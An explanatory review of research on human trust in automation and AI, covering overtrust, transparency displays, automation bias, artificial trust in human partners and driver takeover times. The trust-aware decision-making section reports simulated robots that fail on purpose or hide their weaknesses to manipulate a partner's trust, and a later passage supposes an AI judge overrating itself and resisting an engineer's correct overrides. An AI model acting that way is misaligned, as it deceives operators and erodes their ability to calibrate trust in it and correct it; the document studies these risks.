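Paul Robinette and colleagues tested people's trust in a robot during an apparent emergency in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016). The robot first guided each participant to a meeting room. It guided half of them badly, for example by detouring through the wrong room. Smoke then filled the corridor and an alarm sounded. The robot pointed towards an unfamiliar exit, although participants could have left the way they came in.

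All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had just seen it fail. In small follow-up tests, most people did not leave by the familiar exit even when the robot directed them to a dark room with no visible way out. By contrast, in the team's earlier studies with simulated robots on a screen, people abandoned a robot after it made a mistake.

The gap between the two results is a reason for caution about laboratory studies of trust, since physical danger and time pressure may change how people respond to errors. But it doesn't prove that people would follow a faulty robot in a real fire. Participants may have guessed that the emergency was staged, or followed the robot more because they trusted the experimenters to keep them safe than because they trusted the robot.

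### Showing the operator what the system is doing

Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed three levels of information for displays used by operators who supervise autonomous systems. Level 1 shows the system's current goals and actions. Level 2 adds its reasoning, and level 3 adds its predictions and their uncertainty. For a drone, these might be a planned route, the reason for avoiding a valley, and a 30% chance of running short of fuel.

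In a 2016 experiment by Mercado, Chen and colleagues, participants directed several unmanned vehicles while software recommended a plan for each mission. The software's first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions. When the display showed more levels of information, participants became better at accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones, without taking longer or reporting a higher workload. They also trusted the software more, but their better decisions are stronger evidence that the added information helped, since a persuasive display could raise trust without improving decisions.

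In another 2016 study, Wright, Chen and colleagues had participants guide a convoy using route advice that was right about two-thirds of the time. People who saw the reasons for the advice accepted fewer bad routes than people who saw none. When the researchers added details that were hard to interpret, acceptance of bad routes rose again. Designers therefore need to test whether each addition helps operators reject wrong recommendations, rather than whether operators like it.

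### Trust in "AI" as a whole

Surveys often measure trust in AI in general. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) combined survey questions with a task. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify an aircraft, sometimes with advice from a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly reluctant to use its advice. Those with a little experience relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore move operators from under-trust to over-trust. The experiment compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone, so it can't show that learning about AI caused the pattern. Wrong answers also put no aircraft at risk.

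Professional operators may not know which of their tools use AI. In August 2026 Cindy Hendrikse, a former air traffic services officer, described in allAfrica a survey of controllers from South Africa, Europe, North America and elsewhere. They did not trust AI to do their work, but none knew how their own operations already used it. A controller could therefore report distrusting AI while relying on it all day. The survey also found complacency and fading manual skills, but the article doesn't give the number of respondents. People are also poor judges of what they have failed to notice, so records of behaviour, such as logs of whether drivers watch the road, are better evidence of such lapses.

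Even well-informed operators could not find one level of trust that suits all AI systems, because the systems differ too much. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. Of the remaining 40, the first guesses wrongly on 60% and the second on 5%, and they leave the others unanswered. The first then gives 84 answers, of which 71% are right, and the second gives 62, of which 97% are right. An operator who learned to trust the second model's answers and then switched to the first would accept far more errors, even though both models get the same number of questions right. The task matters too, since a model that rarely guesses about facts may still be overconfident about a scan or a flight path. A useful survey would therefore name the system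 and the task, and researchers would still need to compare operators' reported trust with how often that system is right.

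## Mutual trust: AI systems that judge their human partners

Auto-GCAS is designed on the assumption that a pilot who hasn't pulled up just before a crash is probably unconscious or disoriented. A car that asks its driver to take over relies on the driver being awake and able to steer. Software that accepts an operator's override relies on the operator having a good reason. So even if the operator's trust in the system is perfectly calibrated, the pair can fail, because the system may hand control to an operator who isn't ready or take it from one who is.

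Engineers can make a single assumption about what all users will do. With artificial trust, the system instead estimates what a particular person will do in a particular situation.

### Competence and willingness

*How Should an AI Trust its Human Teammates?* (Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman, 2024) treats artificial trust as a system's belief about whether a person can do a task (competence) and will do it (willingness). This belief is an estimate that the system stores and updates. In her 2026 thesis, Centeio Jorge writes it as T(a, h, τ, ε), system a's belief about how trustworthy human h is for task τ in environment ε. The trust is appropriate if this belief is close to what the person can and will do.

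The definition includes task and environment because a good driver may be a poor pilot, and may drive well in daylight but badly in fog. The system can't observe competence or willingness directly, so it must infer them from signs such as steady steering or the driver's response to earlier warnings.

### When should a car take control?

The thesis gives the example of a dual-mode car, which either the driver or the software can drive. Normally the driver drives and the software gives instructions, taking control if it detects danger. Suppose the driver starts to change lanes while another car is approaching, and the software warns her not to. It must then either leave her in control or take over.

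The numbers below are invented. A collision costs 1,000 units. Taking control costs 20, because it startles the driver, and the software fails to prevent the collision 2% of the time. The two expected costs are:

- Driver keeps control: (1 − chance she can × chance she will) × cost of failure
- Car takes control: software's failure rate × cost of failure + 20

| Situation | She can | She will | Cost if she keeps control | Cost if the car takes control | Better choice |
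|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver usually heeds warnings | 99% | 98% | 30 | 40 | Driver |
| Driver often ignores warnings | 99% | 90% | 109 | 40 | Car |
| Often ignores warnings; heavy spray raises the software's failure rate to 15% | 99% | 90% | 109 | 170 | Driver |
| Often ignores warnings; the only risk is a missed exit, costing 100 | 99% | 90% | 11 | 22 | Driver |

Artificial trust is 89% in all three rows where the driver often ignores warnings, but the better choice also depends on the stakes and the software's reliability.

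Keeping competence and willingness separate helps the designer choose a remedy. If the driver ignores warnings because she doubts them, the car could show her the approaching vehicle. If that raised her willingness to 98%, she could safely keep control. An explanation would do little for a drowsy driver. The car's estimate of the driver therefore depends partly on how much she trusts the car, so researchers study the two kinds of trust together.

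If the software mistakes a driver who heeds warnings for one who ignores them, it takes control unnecessarily and adds 10 units of expected cost. Mistaking a driver who ignores warnings for one who heeds them is worse, adding 69 units.

### Learning from what people do

Centeio Jorge and colleagues studied which signs a system could use to judge a person's trustworthiness. They started from a model in organisational psychology in which people judge a colleague's ability, benevolence and integrity. They had 54 people collect products in a simulated supermarket alongside simple artificial agents, logged each person's behaviour, and asked participants about their own trustworthiness and goals.

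Signs of all three qualities were related to trustworthiness, but people's strategy for the game mattered more. Participants weighed the benefits of a task against the time and effort it would take. Someone who ignores a request for help may therefore be saving time rather than lacking goodwill. Software that treated this behavior as a fixed trait would make bad predictions when the rewards changed. In later work, Centeio Jorge switched to estimating competence and willingness for each task.

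A system's own failures also affect how much people help it. *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* (Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 54 people twice played a game, working with a virtual robot to move boxes out of a house. Heavy boxes needed two carriers. A player could carry a medium box alone, but thirty times more slowly, so the researchers could see whether people stopped cooperating even when this slowed them down. For half of the players, the robot failed during the second game.

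The failure made people less trustworthy towards the robot, and made them trust and like it less. A robot that predicted as much help after a failure as before would therefore overestimate its partner's trustworthiness. But a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the person has become a worse teammate, because it can be sensible to stop relying on a faulty robot. The effect may also be specific to joint work. An earlier study by Salem and colleagues, in which a robot only asked people to do things, suggested that lower trust might not make people less cooperative.

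A system can also assign work according to what people say they are willing to do. In the simulated rescue described among the design studies, Centeio Jorge used water to make half of the search areas unpleasant. The water slowed participants down and set off a repeated beep, and participants were told to spend as little time in it as possible. After a practice round, they rated their willingness to work in water, on dry ground, nearby and far away. One robot assigned them the areas that best matched their ratings. The other divided the areas equally by effort, without using the ratings.

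Participants wanted robots to consider their preferences only when the work was not critical. In urgent work, they put efficiency first. Some of these answers concerned imagined missions, and the experimenters had created the dislike of water, so professional rescuers might answer differently. Even in an emergency, when a system could reasonably ignore a firefighter's preferences, it would still need to estimate willingness, meaning whether the firefighter will do the task.

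### Planning around a person's trust

In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) designed a robot that estimates how much its partner trusts it and plans accordingly. The robot and a person clear three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Whenever the robot reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or step in and move the object instead. The team earns 1 point if the robot moves a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass, but nothing if the person steps in. The team loses 4 points if the robot drops the can, 9 if it drops the glass and none if it drops a bottle.

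The robot treats trust as a hidden state that it must infer from the person's actions. It assigns a probability to each of seven levels of trust and updates these probabilities after every move. It plans several moves ahead, allowing for how each one is likely to change the person's trust. This mathematical framework is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The researchers used data from 222 people to learn how success and failure change trust, and how trust affects whether people step in.

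An example with invented numbers shows how the inference works. Suppose trust is either high or low, and the robot initially treats the two as equally likely. People with high trust let it take the glass 80% of the time, and people with low trust let it do so 20% of the time. If the person lets it take the glass, the chance that their trust is high rises from 50% to 80%. For a bottle, the figures might be 90% and 80%, so letting the robot take one raises the chance only to 53%. The robot therefore learns little about the person's trust by moving a bottle, but doing so is a safe way to build that trust.

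The trust-aware robot moved the bottles first and the glass last, while a comparison robot that ignored trust started with the glass. Neither robot dropped anything in the tests. Among 201 people who watched videos of the robot online, those with the trust-aware version stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass than those with the comparison version. In a test with 20 people and a real robot, those with the trust-aware version never stepped in for the can and stepped in 71% less often for the glass.

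The order clearly mattered, but the robot may not have needed a model of trust to choose it. The experiment did not test a fixed rule of starting with unbreakable objects, which might have worked equally well. The model with trust also fitted people's choices only slightly better than a simpler model without it.

### How a system could learn to win too much trust

A robot that can predict how its actions affect trust can also manipulate it. Chen and colleagues simulated a robot that dropped the glass 90% of the time and could fail on purpose with any object. When they rewarded it for points, it reached for the can first to test how much its partner trusted it. If the partner let it continue, it deliberately fumbled the bottles to make the partner more likely to step in when it reached for the glass.

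A robot rewarded for trust instead of points reached for the glass first. Trust is lowest at the start, so its partner was most likely to step in then and never see it fail. This robot averaged −1.65 points, compared with −1.36 for the one rewarded for points. A system rewarded for gaining trust can therefore learn to hide its weaknesses, so that operators trust it more than they should. Nobody has tested either strategy on people.

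Fumbling on purpose is also a poor way to calibrate trust, because it leads the partner to believe the robot can't handle bottles. The arm in this work could not speak, but a robot with a screen could show how often it drops glasses.

Rewarding a robot only for its task is also unsafe. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, modelled people who infer a robot's goal by assuming that its actions are rational. A robot using this model exploited that assumption to pursue its goal more efficiently. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), a robot rewarded only for its mission could become manipulative, and adding a reward for trust corrected this. *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) limits how much task performance the robot may give up to earn a trust reward.

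However, rewarding a system for being trusted doesn't make that trust match its ability. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) proposes "trust satisficing", in which the robot adapts its behaviour to the level of trust the situation requires. Centeio Jorge's thesis suggests that a system should estimate both its own trustworthiness and how trustworthy the person considers it, then minimise the gap between the two estimates. This would guard against excessive trust only if the system's estimate of its own trustworthiness were accurate.

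### Models that prefer their own work

AI models that judge work can favour their own. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce this bias and could make it worse. The bias would do most harm where people still do better work than the models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees. In an earlier round, with tasks that included graphic design and planning research projects, the leading models scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026).

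Such a bias could distort artificial trust. Suppose an engineer is right on 75% of one type of case and the AI on 70%. Under the learning-to-defer rule, the AI should pass these cases to the engineer. If it estimates its own accuracy at 80%, it keeps them and makes five more mistakes per hundred cases than she would. It might also record her correct overrides as errors, lower its estimate of her accuracy and resist her next override more strongly.

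Developers could reduce this risk by scoring the person and the AI against confirmed outcomes instead of letting the AI judge both. The bias may be weaker or stronger in a clinic or a cockpit, because responding to an operator's override differs from grading finished work.

### Feedback loops between trucks

Misjudgements on one side can affect the other. *Human-Machine Bidirectional Trust-Aware Analysis and Design for Human-Led Truck Platooning* (Li, Yu and Lu, 2026) models this for a human-driven truck that leads automated ones. The automated truck behind rates the driver on consistency, obeying the rules and adapting to conditions. A higher rating lets it follow more closely, which saves fuel. The driver trusts the automated truck less if the gap is wider or narrower than they expect.

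In the positive loop, when the automated truck follows well, the driver trusts it more. The driver then relaxes and drives more smoothly, which raises the truck's rating of the driver. In the negative loop, a driving error lowers the rating, and the truck widens the gap. The driver finds this overcautious, loses trust and drives worse.

Li and colleagues tested the model only in a simulation of about three seconds, with assumed values and no human drivers. At 100 km/h, a half-second driving error widened the gap from about 28 metres to 37 or 38. Both kinds of trust fell but recovered once the error ended, rather than spiralling down. The loop is also weak with the values they chose. By their equations, a driver with average expectations would lose only about 5% in driving quality even if the gap stayed at 37.5 metres.

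Li and colleagues also assume in their model that drivers who trust the automation drive better. They acknowledge that some drivers may become less vigilant when they relax, so rising trust could worsen their driving.

### Does mutual trust improve results?

There is very little evidence that mutual trust improves results beyond what calibrated human trust already achieves. Tielman, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust*, note that studies of human-AI teams typically measure only the people's trust in the AI.

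Neither the table-clearing experiment nor the rescue simulation compared a pair in which only the human's trust was well calibrated with one in which both sides judged each other well. The table-clearing experiment came closest, since people stepped in less often when the robot took account of how much they trusted it, but the robot did not estimate how well they could do a task. In the rescue simulation, using people's stated willingness did not significantly increase trust.

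Larger teams are even harder to study. Anna-Sophie Ulfert and colleagues argue that teamwork needs trust in both directions. Frameworks for team trust cover individuals, pairs and whole teams. For example, a rescue coordinator might trust a firefighter and a robot separately but not as a pair, because the two have never worked together. Researchers have mostly defined these levels rather than shown that measuring them helps a team.

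### Objections

Some researchers reject the word "trust" for machines and prefer "expectation" or "reliability". Supporters of the term reply that "artificial trust" is a separate technical term that doesn't imply human feelings. Li and colleagues call their truck's estimate a "reliance score". The choice of word doesn't change the calculations, but it may affect operators. Centeio Jorge suggests that people who believe a robot distrusts them are likely to cooperate less, so a warning that "the car doesn't trust you" could make the driver's behaviour worse.

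Surveillance is a more serious concern. A system that estimates whether a driver is tired or unwilling has to collect data about the driver, and an employer could use the estimates to discipline or dismiss people. Centeio Jorge warns that machines with the power to distrust people could harm them or undermine their autonomy. Her thesis recommends asking people directly about their competence and willingness, and making the calculation explicit so that they can challenge it. This would help, but a driver who fears losing work may not admit to being tired. Limits on who can see the estimates and how long they are kept would also matter.

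A system that acts on its estimates can also take decisions away from people. Centeio Jorge responds that people need ways to give feedback and keep meaningful control, although she adds that more oversight requires more effort from them. In an emergency, a driver may have no time to object to the car's judgement.

The hardest objection is that there is no ground truth for how trustworthy a person is. People may misjudge themselves, and researchers who choose their own signs of trustworthiness may confirm their assumptions. Centeio Jorge suggests comparing each model with a simple baseline, such as one that trusts everyone equally, to see which leads to better team performance.

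For a narrow question, such as whether a driver braked in time, the car can check its estimate of the driver's ability against the outcome. But if the car takes control, nobody learns what the driver would have done, so a low estimate can persist without evidence. The driver also gets less practice, so an estimate that was too low at first may eventually become accurate. Regular manual driving in safe conditions, similar to the periods of manual control Bainbridge recommended for plant operators, would maintain the driver's skill and give the car evidence to correct its estimate.

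## Experiments on missed machine errors

People who supervise a machine usually have other work to do at the same time. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how this affects their ability to catch the machine's mistakes. In two experiments, 40 people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They tracked a target by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. Participants had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

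The routine's reliability was the percentage of malfunctions it detected. This stayed constant at either a low or a high level for some participants and switched between the two every 10 minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were much worse at spotting its failures than those whose routine had changing reliability. When participants only had to monitor the systems, they caught failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether reliability was constant or changing.

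So people could see the failures when they looked for them, but missed them when they also had to attend to tracking and fuel and the routine gave them no new reason to look. This doesn't contradict Bainbridge's point about vigilance, because no session lasted longer than half an hour.

### Where the attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review explains both complacency and automation bias through attention. An operator with several tasks gives less attention to a machine that has been working well. Usually nothing goes wrong as a result, so the operator has no reason to start checking again. Automation bias can occur even when the operator checks, because people can look at a reading that contradicts the machine without taking it in.

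The review concluded that these problems affect experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not fix them. Practice with a reliable machine could even make operators check less, since they learn that checking rarely finds an error.

People can miss machine errors even when they have no competing tasks. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) cites an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in people with only one task, especially when the machine's output was hard to verify. In 2026, researchers at the Wharton School used the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny, which can happen when someone asks a chatbot a single question.

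### When skipping a check makes sense

Neville Moray, who ran the pasteurisation experiment with Lee, objected that the word "complacency" implies the operator should have checked more. If a machine rarely fails, checking it rarely may be the best use of limited attention. Even an operator who divides attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when the machine fails. To show complacency, researchers therefore need to show that the operator checked less than the failure rate and the consequences justified, not just that the operator missed a failure.

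Suppose checking a case costs $1, an undetected error costs $500, and the machine makes one error in 1,000 cases. Without checks, errors cost an average of $0.50 per case, so checking every case would cost more than it saves. If checks catch every error, they save money only when the error rate is above one in 500. If they catch only 80% of errors, that threshold rises to one in 400.

The operator doesn't have to treat every case alike, though. Suppose 80% of the errors fall in 100 recognisably difficult cases out of every 1,000:

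| Policy, per 1,000 cases | Cost of checks | Expected cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Check everything | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Check the 100 difficult cases | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Moray's argument therefore supports selective checking more than no checking. It also depends on the operator knowing the error rate, which is hard to learn when errors are rare. If the machine is wrong once in 250 cases, twice the rate at which checking becomes worthwhile, an operator who carefully checks 500 cases still has a 13% chance of finding no errors. An operator who found none might reasonably stop checking, and would then be unlikely to discover that checking was worthwhile.

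In this example, the same person does the checking and bears the loss from errors. In a hospital, the radiologist spends time checking, but the patient suffers if an aneurysm goes unreported. Suppose the radiologist bears only a tenth of the loss, or 50 units, through blame and distress. Checking is then worthwhile for her only if the AI is wrong more than once in 50 cases. If the error rate is between one in 500 and one in 50, she has a reason to skip checks that are worthwhile for her and the patient combined.

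Telling the radiologist to be more careful would not change her incentive to under-check. The hospital could change it by giving her more time for each scan or by holding her responsible for more of the loss when she misses an error. If the hospital instead judges her by the number of scans she reads per hour, time spent checking lowers her count, so the hospital is partly responsible for the under-checking, even though she is the one who misses the error.

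### Does more automation make failures worse?

A machine's failures also do more harm if the operator is badly placed to recover from them. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the view that this problem grows with the degree of automation (DOA), meaning how much of the work the machine does. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. On this view, more automation improves performance while the machine works but worsens it when the machine fails.

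Their main evidence is their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. It ranked the experimental conditions by degree of automation and by performance, then scored how closely the two rankings matched, from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical). The average score was +0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after the automation had broken down and people had to work by hand. These scores don't measure how large the gains and losses in performance were.

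The trade-off was much stronger in experiments that compared a machine that analysed information with one that also chose what to do. The average for performance after a breakdown was −0.90 in these comparisons, though this comes from very few experiments. One explanation is that people who choose actions themselves stay more aware of the situation. On this evidence, a designer worried about breakdowns should leave the operator some part in choosing the action, even if the machine does all the analysis.

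Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study the control of nuclear plants, doubt that this applies to skilled work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and that one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. More automation improved routine performance in one of the four, worsened it in another and made no difference in the other two. It had no effect on situation awareness, which is how well people know what is going on, in the three that measured it.

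*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reported a test with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant. The crews followed operating procedures either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. More automation improved their situation awareness but did not change their workload or how well they handled failures.

*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes two related studies. In one, automated procedures made routine work more efficient without affecting performance during failures, but the participants were mostly engineers who worked alone and did not have to use the software. In the other, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators dealt with its failures. Experts identified 17 episodes in which operators had probably been out of the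 loop, but the researchers concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred.

Wickens and colleagues reply that the 2019 experiment did not test the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the software itself stops or gives wrong guidance. In the experiment, a valve in the plant did not close, but the software guiding the crews kept working. Software that helps people manage faults should help in that case. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine performance and performance when the software fails.

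They also object to the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators how important various readings were. An operator may know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The crews reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts. With eight crews in each version, the experiment could also have missed a real loss of performance. Jamieson and Skraaning had already answered part of this criticism by noting that other experiments in the same laboratory, with very similar methods, did detect the effects researchers expected.

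The reply is convincing about the faulty valve, but it doesn't provide the missing evidence from professionals, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for complex workplaces. For now, the trade-off is well supported for people who have practised a laboratory task for a few hours, but uncertain for trained crews. In a better test, licensed crews would use software that occasionally skips a step or recommends the wrong one, and researchers would score the crews' work both when the software is right and when it is wrong.

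### Professionals who receive wrong advice

Researchers have run simpler experiments of this kind with doctors. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies of automation bias published between January 2015 and April 2025, with 19,774 participants. In one, by Bond and colleagues, 30 doctors interpreted electrocardiograms, sometimes with an automated diagnosis. Wrong automated diagnoses cut accuracy from 85% to 42% among doctors training as heart specialists, and from 86% to 27% among the others. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions cut inexperienced radiologists' accuracy from 80% to 20%. Accuracy fell less among very experienced radiologists.

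These drops show how much wrong advice can sway a doctor, but not how many patients it would harm. When Bond's doctors saw a single automated diagnosis, it was wrong half the time. A clinic would soon stop using a system that inaccurate, and doctors who noticed the errors would have had good reason to check its advice. If the system were wrong once in 100 cases, the same drop would mean losing less than one correct diagnosis per 100 patients, although doctors might also check such a system less.

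Experienced radiologists were less likely than beginners to accept the AI's category when it was more serious than the image justified, but they overlooked problems about as often. Matzen and colleagues also found that people had more trouble noticing a target the AI had missed than noticing a false alarm. A radiologist can check a false mark by looking where it points, but she has to search the whole scan to find an aneurysm the AI left unmarked.

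Some studies in the review found no general tendency to follow the machine. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked people to use a computer's score to decide whether to end teachers' contracts. Participants were more willing to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than a Dutch one. Two other teams found that people followed advice mainly when it matched what they already believed. Such people would catch many machine errors but miss those that confirm their prejudices.

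The review can't show how common automation bias is, because it selected studies that focused on over-reliance. It also treats complacency and automation bias as one thing. The studies it covers most often counted how many people agreed with wrong advice, which doesn't show whether those people had checked the advice.

### Making people answer for their checks

If people skip checks because somebody else bears the loss, making them accountable should help. Le and Kunz tested this in six experiments with 1,370 participants (*When humans stop thinking*, 2026). In the first, people played marketing employees who had to approve four AI-written posts for a clothing shop. Two posts contained errors, such as a claim that the shop was open around the clock. One group had to verify everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. The other group only had to do a basic check before the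 posts could go straight to the client.

Participants who felt less accountable scored higher on a measure of complacency. Each extra point of complacency raised the odds of accepting a false post by about 60% for one post and 75% for the other. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment, in which 160 retail workers checked an AI summary of customer reviews. Neither their years of experience nor their readiness to use AI affected how complacent they were. In a third experiment, low accountability was associated with complacency but not with a belief that the AI knew better. This supports treating insufficient checking and excessive faith in the AI as separate problems.

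The evidence that accountability itself reduces errors is weaker than it may appear, because the main analyses used participants' ratings of how accountable they felt, not the instructions they were randomly assigned. Conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more carefully, whatever instructions they receive. In these three experiments, feeling less accountable also had no significant effect on accepting errors beyond its link with complacency.

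The implied benefit of strict accountability is also modest. Suppose half the participants would accept a false output when strictly accountable. If the link with complacency is causal, a rough calculation from the published coefficients suggests that the looser instructions would raise that share to between 52% and 57%, depending on the experiment. The 57% figure comes from the experiment in which the instructions most changed how accountable people felt.

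In a fourth experiment, participants checked an AI's report on a customer's refund request. The link between low accountability and complacency was strongest when the procedure was complex and the workload heavy, as the attentional account predicts. But participants only read that they had other urgent tasks and never had to do them. Le and Kunz also found that complacency led to fewer accepted errors when people were accountable for the result of their work than when they were accountable for following the procedure. An operator who is accountable only for the procedure can record the AI's output as reviewed without reading it.

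Simply reminding people of their responsibility may achieve little. Romeo and Conti describe a study by Kupfer and colleagues in which people chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Stressing their responsibility did not significantly change how thoroughly they verified its recommendations. Telling them that the AI could make errors did, and people who verified more made more accurate decisions. A warning takes almost no time, whereas reviewing every justification may take a manager as long as the original check.

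### Deciding before seeing the advice

Designers can also make the software require this effort. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested three designs that did so, which they called cognitive forcing functions. In the first, people decided on their own and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's. In the second they had to ask for the AI's advice, and in the third they had to wait for it. According to Romeo and Conti, people who used these designs followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice immediately with an explanation or a measure of its uncertainty. When the AI was right, the two groups did about equally well.

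People disliked the designs that helped them and found those designs more demanding. They trusted and preferred the simpler ones. A company that relied on its users' preferences would probably have picked the worse design.

Later studies in the review directly compared showing people the AI's suggestion before and after they formed their own judgement. Agudo and colleagues found that people who saw it first were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. But Cabitza and colleagues found that seeing it first made doctors' diagnoses more accurate overall. Doctors who gave their own answer first sometimes clung to it, and sometimes trusted the AI too much after it had agreed with them.

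The better order therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose that deciding first makes people reject an extra 2% of the right advice and an extra 30% of the wrong advice. If the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, they lose 1.6 correct answers and avoid 6 errors. If it is right in 95, they lose 1.9 correct answers and avoid only 1.5 errors, so deciding first makes the results slightly worse. A hospital might still accept that if the avoided errors are missed cancers and the extra mistakes are false alarms.

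In a study by Cao and colleagues, people who decided first were swayed more by the AI when they had less time for the final decision, and trusted their own judgement more when they had a longer first look. Asking a radiologist for her own opinion is of little use unless she has enough time to form it.

### Letting people see the machine fail

In their 1993 experiments, Parasuraman and colleagues found that people stayed alert when the machine's reliability varied. This suggests varying it on purpose, but a machine that is deliberately worse some of the time also leaves more for people to catch. Suppose a routine normally detects 90 of 100 malfunctions and its operator finds 3 of the other 10, so the pair misses 7. If the routine alternates between detecting 90% and 60%, it leaves 25 on average. The operator must then find 18 of them, or 72%, for the pair to do as well as before.

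An operator who practises with a reliable machine may never see an error. An instructor can insert a few wrong recommendations during training and tell the operator afterwards, without making the real machine less reliable. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found in 2008 that people who had met such failures in training later checked a decision aid's advice more thoroughly. None of the 18 experiments in the lumberjack meta-analysis used training with planted failures, so its results may exaggerate the losses among operators who have had it.

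Showing people a system's failures too early can make them trust it too little. Nourani and colleagues found that people who saw a system's weaknesses first made fewer errors with it but underestimated what it could do, while those who saw its strengths first relied on it more and made more errors. An instructor would therefore do better to show both successes and failures, in roughly the cases where the real system succeeds and fails.

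### Showing where the machine is unsure

Uncertainty displays are easy to add and could let operators focus their checking on the cases the AI marks as doubtful. In Buçinca's experiment, however, showing people uncertainty protected them from wrong advice less than making them think first did. Tatasciore and Loft found that feedback designed to calibrate people's trust did not help.

Such a display can work only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. On the deception tasks that Xu and colleagues studied, the AI's confidence did not indicate whether it was wrong. In the earlier example, checking 100 difficult cases cost 100 units and saved 400, because those cases contained most of the errors. If the AI marked 100 cases no better than chance, they would contain only a tenth of the errors, and checking them would cost 100 units and save only 50.

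## Simulator and test-track studies of handover

An operator who must take over from a failed machine has to do more than notice the failure. A radiologist who doubts the AI's mark can spend another minute on the scan, but a driver at 120 km/h travels about 33 metres every second. The car covers 100 metres during a 3-second takeover and 333 metres during a 10-second one.

### The steps of a handover

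Suppose a level 3 car is driving itself along a motorway while its driver reads a message on her phone. The car detects roadworks that it can't handle and sounds a request. The driver then has to:

1. notice the request
2. look up at the road
3. put down the phone and get her hands and feet on the controls
4. understand the scene, including which lane is closed and who is beside her
5. choose whether to brake or change lanes
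6. act, and bring the car under stable control

These steps overlap, and her hands can reach the wheel well before she understands the scene. *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2024), a study of where people looked on public roads, warns that drivers may take control before they are aware of the traffic or of a threat. A car that treats a hand on the wheel as proof of readiness could therefore hand over control to someone who doesn't yet know what the problem is.

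Studies stop measuring takeover time at different points, which makes their results hard to compare. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, defines it as the time from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. The driver may need several more seconds to get the car under stable control.

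### How long takeovers take

Liang and colleagues found no single takeover time that fits all situations. For average times, they still rely on *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, but individual averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

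Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same study, which is the best evidence of what causes the differences:

| Change | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the car reaches its limit | 1.35 seconds longer |
| Holding a device | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand (few studies) | 1.19 seconds longer |
| A visual task without a handheld device | 0.29 seconds longer |
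| Second takeover instead of first | 1.00 second shorter |
| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual request (few studies) | 1.41 seconds shorter |

Drivers given more time use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat, so the first row doesn't mean that extra time is harmful. A fast takeover can be a bad sign, since some drivers under time pressure brake or swerve dangerously hard. Age had no clear effect, perhaps because older drivers compensate for slower reactions by being more cautious.

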